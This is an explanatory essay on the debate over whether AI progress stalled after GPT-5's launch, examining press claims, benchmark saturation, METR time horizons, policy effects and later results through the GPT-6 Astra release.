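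The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* relied on the failure of Orion, a model Altman had told employees in the spring of 2024 would be significantly better than GPT-4. According to the article, the failure strengthened industry fears that the scaling law, the observed pattern that larger training runs produce predictably better models, "wasn't a law after all".

The Financial Times relied mostly on interviews, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said people had expected "something totally new" from GPT-5 and had not got it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, said AI companies were coming to terms with building infrastructure for products instead of just bigger models. The newspaper also quoted Altman saying that chatbots were "not going to get much better".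 Altman had added that AI models were still improving rapidly, so he probably meant that chatbots had little room left to improve at ordinary conversation.

Another quotation was misleading as first published. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, had said it made sense for people to focus on applications more than on AGI. The newspaper left out his next sentence, in which he said that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly", but restored it after he complained.

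The easiest argument to check came from New Scientist reporter Alex Wilkins, who wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When the newsletter Obsolete asked him which ones, he named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

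### Saturated tests and missing models

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that both tests were close to saturation. GPT-4 had scored 67% on HumanEval, up from GPT-3's 0%, so no later model could gain more than 33 points. Measured by failures, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 failed about a third as many problems as GPT-3 (33% versus 100%), while GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4 (6.6% versus 33%).

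Harder tests left more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, Obsolete compared a score of 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo, a version from late 2023, with 65% for GPT-5. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, but both figures are far above 2.8%. GPT-5 could also take in 400,000 tokens at a time, compared with 33,000 for GPT-4, and processing a million tokens cost $3.44, down from $37.50.

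The newsletter's main complaint was that people were comparing GPT-5 with the wrong models. When GPT-4 appeared, the public knew only ChatGPT, which ran on older technology. By August 2025 several companies were releasing strong models almost every month, and people judged GPT-5 against the latest of them.

Mowshowitz similarly argued that GPT-5 was a fairly small advance because OpenAI's own reasoning models, o1 and o3, had "already covered a lot of ground". He quoted Dean Ball, who thought that frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025, when o3 came out, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Another commentator said that OpenAI should have called o3 GPT-5. The name would then have come earlier and marked a larger advance, and the model released in August 2025 might have seemed like a routine update.

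Mowshowitz also said GPT-5 was not much of a test of scaling, because OpenAI had not trained it with much more computing power. Altman explained that OpenAI could have made "another giant model" but lacked the processors to serve it to everyone who would want it, so it aimed for a smart model that was cheap to run. This weakens Marcus's use of GPT-5 as evidence. Orion was a better test because OpenAI did make it much larger.

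Altman went further in an October 2025 interview with Wired, saying that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Checking this requires a scale on which all three models have scores and none is near the maximum.

### A comparison by time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has such a scale, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model may take much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that a computer can mark them.

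METR gives a model each task several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, but the chance on a particular task of that length can be higher or lower. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

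In August 2025 METR's time horizon figures were nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had therefore grown about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete took this to suggest "a relative slowdown", although it noted that the second gap between releases was five months shorter. Adjusted for that difference, growth was slightly faster in the second period. The horizon doubled on average every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (nearly 4.8 doublings in 29 months), compared with every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 (just over five doublings in 34 months).

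In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170, with more than twice as many that take people at least eight hours. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR did not retest GPT-3, so the revised comparison uses GPT-3's old score, as METR did for its own long-term trend.

| Estimates | GPT-3 to GPT-4 (34 months) | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (29 months) |
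|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 33-fold, doubling every 6.7 months | 27-fold, doubling every 6.1 months |
| January 2026 | 23-fold, doubling every 7.5 months | 61-fold, doubling every 4.9 months |

The revised figures support what Altman told Wired about the size of the leap, at least for tasks of this kind, but the figures available at the time did not. The change shows how much the answer depends on which tasks are used. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

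In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even if GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would still be about 49 times GPT-4's. The margins of error are larger than this correction. METR's range is 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4. Comparing the low end for GPT-5 with the high end for GPT-4 gives a 17-fold increase, or a doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but even this pessimistic estimate gives little sign of a slowdown.

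### The effect in Washington

The idea that AI had stalled spread quickly among policymakers. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Dave Kasten, who campaigns on AI safety and did not think GPT-5 had failed, said many people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that it had.

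Mowshowitz called this a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released r1, a good reasoning model that he considered well behind the best American ones. Its low reported cost and popular app led people to believe that China had caught up. He thought GPT-5's clumsy launch was making American AI look weaker than it was. He feared that this would lead the government to stop preparing for AGI.

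The evidence that GPT-5 changed any policy is thin. Obsolete noted that soon after Sacks's post, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which the government had previously blocked. But Nvidia had announced in July that the government would grant the licences. The Financial Times cited analysts who said Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to spreading American chips and models around the world. Mowshowitz, who opposed that policy, pointed out that the administration had adopted it months earlier. Sacks had argued for it since he took office, and the government had agreed its chip deal with the United Arab Emirates before GPT-5 launched. Mowshowitz concluded that the launch had given these officials a new talking point for a policy they had already chosen.

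### The results of the following year

Scores on one difficult test suggest that AI progress did not stall in August 2025. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the test was revised, but the revision can't plausibly account for a difference of more than 90 points.

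Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can keep comparing models after individual tests become too easy. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score later that month.

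Measures of AI ability suggest that progress had sped up by 2025, when some people saw a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible curves to four such measures and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, dates the change in Epoch's index to the middle or end of 2024, when the index began rising about twice as fast. By this measure, the faster progress had lasted for most of a year when GPT-5 came out.

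In March 2026 METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, more than three times its estimate for GPT-5. By May its test had too few difficult tasks, and METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

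High benchmark scores do not translate directly into useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI had found in its own work, and 41 times what Google had found. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend METR's curve. It doesn't suggest that progress had stalled, because OpenAI's internal figure was also growing, though more slowly than the forecasts.

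### What OpenAI's training record revealed

Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 make The New Yorker's account of trouble with scaling look more plausible. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, contains the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The later stages, which include the training of reasoning models, do not affect this measure.

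Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how researchers calculate a model's log-perplexity, or loss. They give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A lower number means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

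In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

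Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the graph shows little improvement in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Critics who said in August 2025 that OpenAI was struggling to get more out of pretraining were broadly right. But they were wrong to conclude that AI as a whole was slowing, because OpenAI had found another way to improve its models.

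People disagree about why the loss then started to fall so fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and was catching up, using research that had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the rapid fall may not last. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data. But Anthropic's loss has been falling too, according to a graph by its chief science officer in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

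Marcus's claim that scaling alone would not be enough for AGI is compatible with what followed, since OpenAI made most of its gains up to late 2025 by adding reasoning to its models. His broader diagnosis, that GPT-5's failures came from a basic inability to go beyond the training data, looks less plausible, because a successor built with the same general approach solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems thirteen months later.

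The claim that GPT-5 was a small step over o3 is also correct. It scored about six points higher than o3 on SWE-bench Verified. METR's revised estimates of the models' time horizons were 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, less than a doubling. But OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier, so even a step of this size was consistent with rapid progress.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

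OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and the beginning of the AGI era, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). When reporters asked whether it could herald AGI, he was more tentative, saying "I think it might be about this model." A year earlier, on the day he posted the Death Star, Altman had told reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI.

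Brockman's claim was bolder than anything Altman had said about GPT-5's place on the path to AGI, but it was also easier to dispute because it was more definite than Altman's picture. Brockman had named the model and said what he thought it might be. People define AGI in different ways, so no single test could settle the matter, but they could at least compare Astra's abilities with a definition.

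OpenAI was also more direct about danger than Altman had been in the Death Star post, which left anyone who read it as a warning to guess what he feared. The company said that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI first gave access to a limited number of organisations. Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that OpenAI was already slowing parts of its development.

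Reviewers were still sceptical. In *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, Martindale (2026) called the company's claims bold and the model "certainly capable", but thought that benchmarks showed many of the usual weaknesses and that widespread use would depend mostly on cost and access. GPT-5 had met similar objections. However, Astra had set a record on Epoch's index and nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier, so its critics were arguing over whether a very large advance amounted to AGI.
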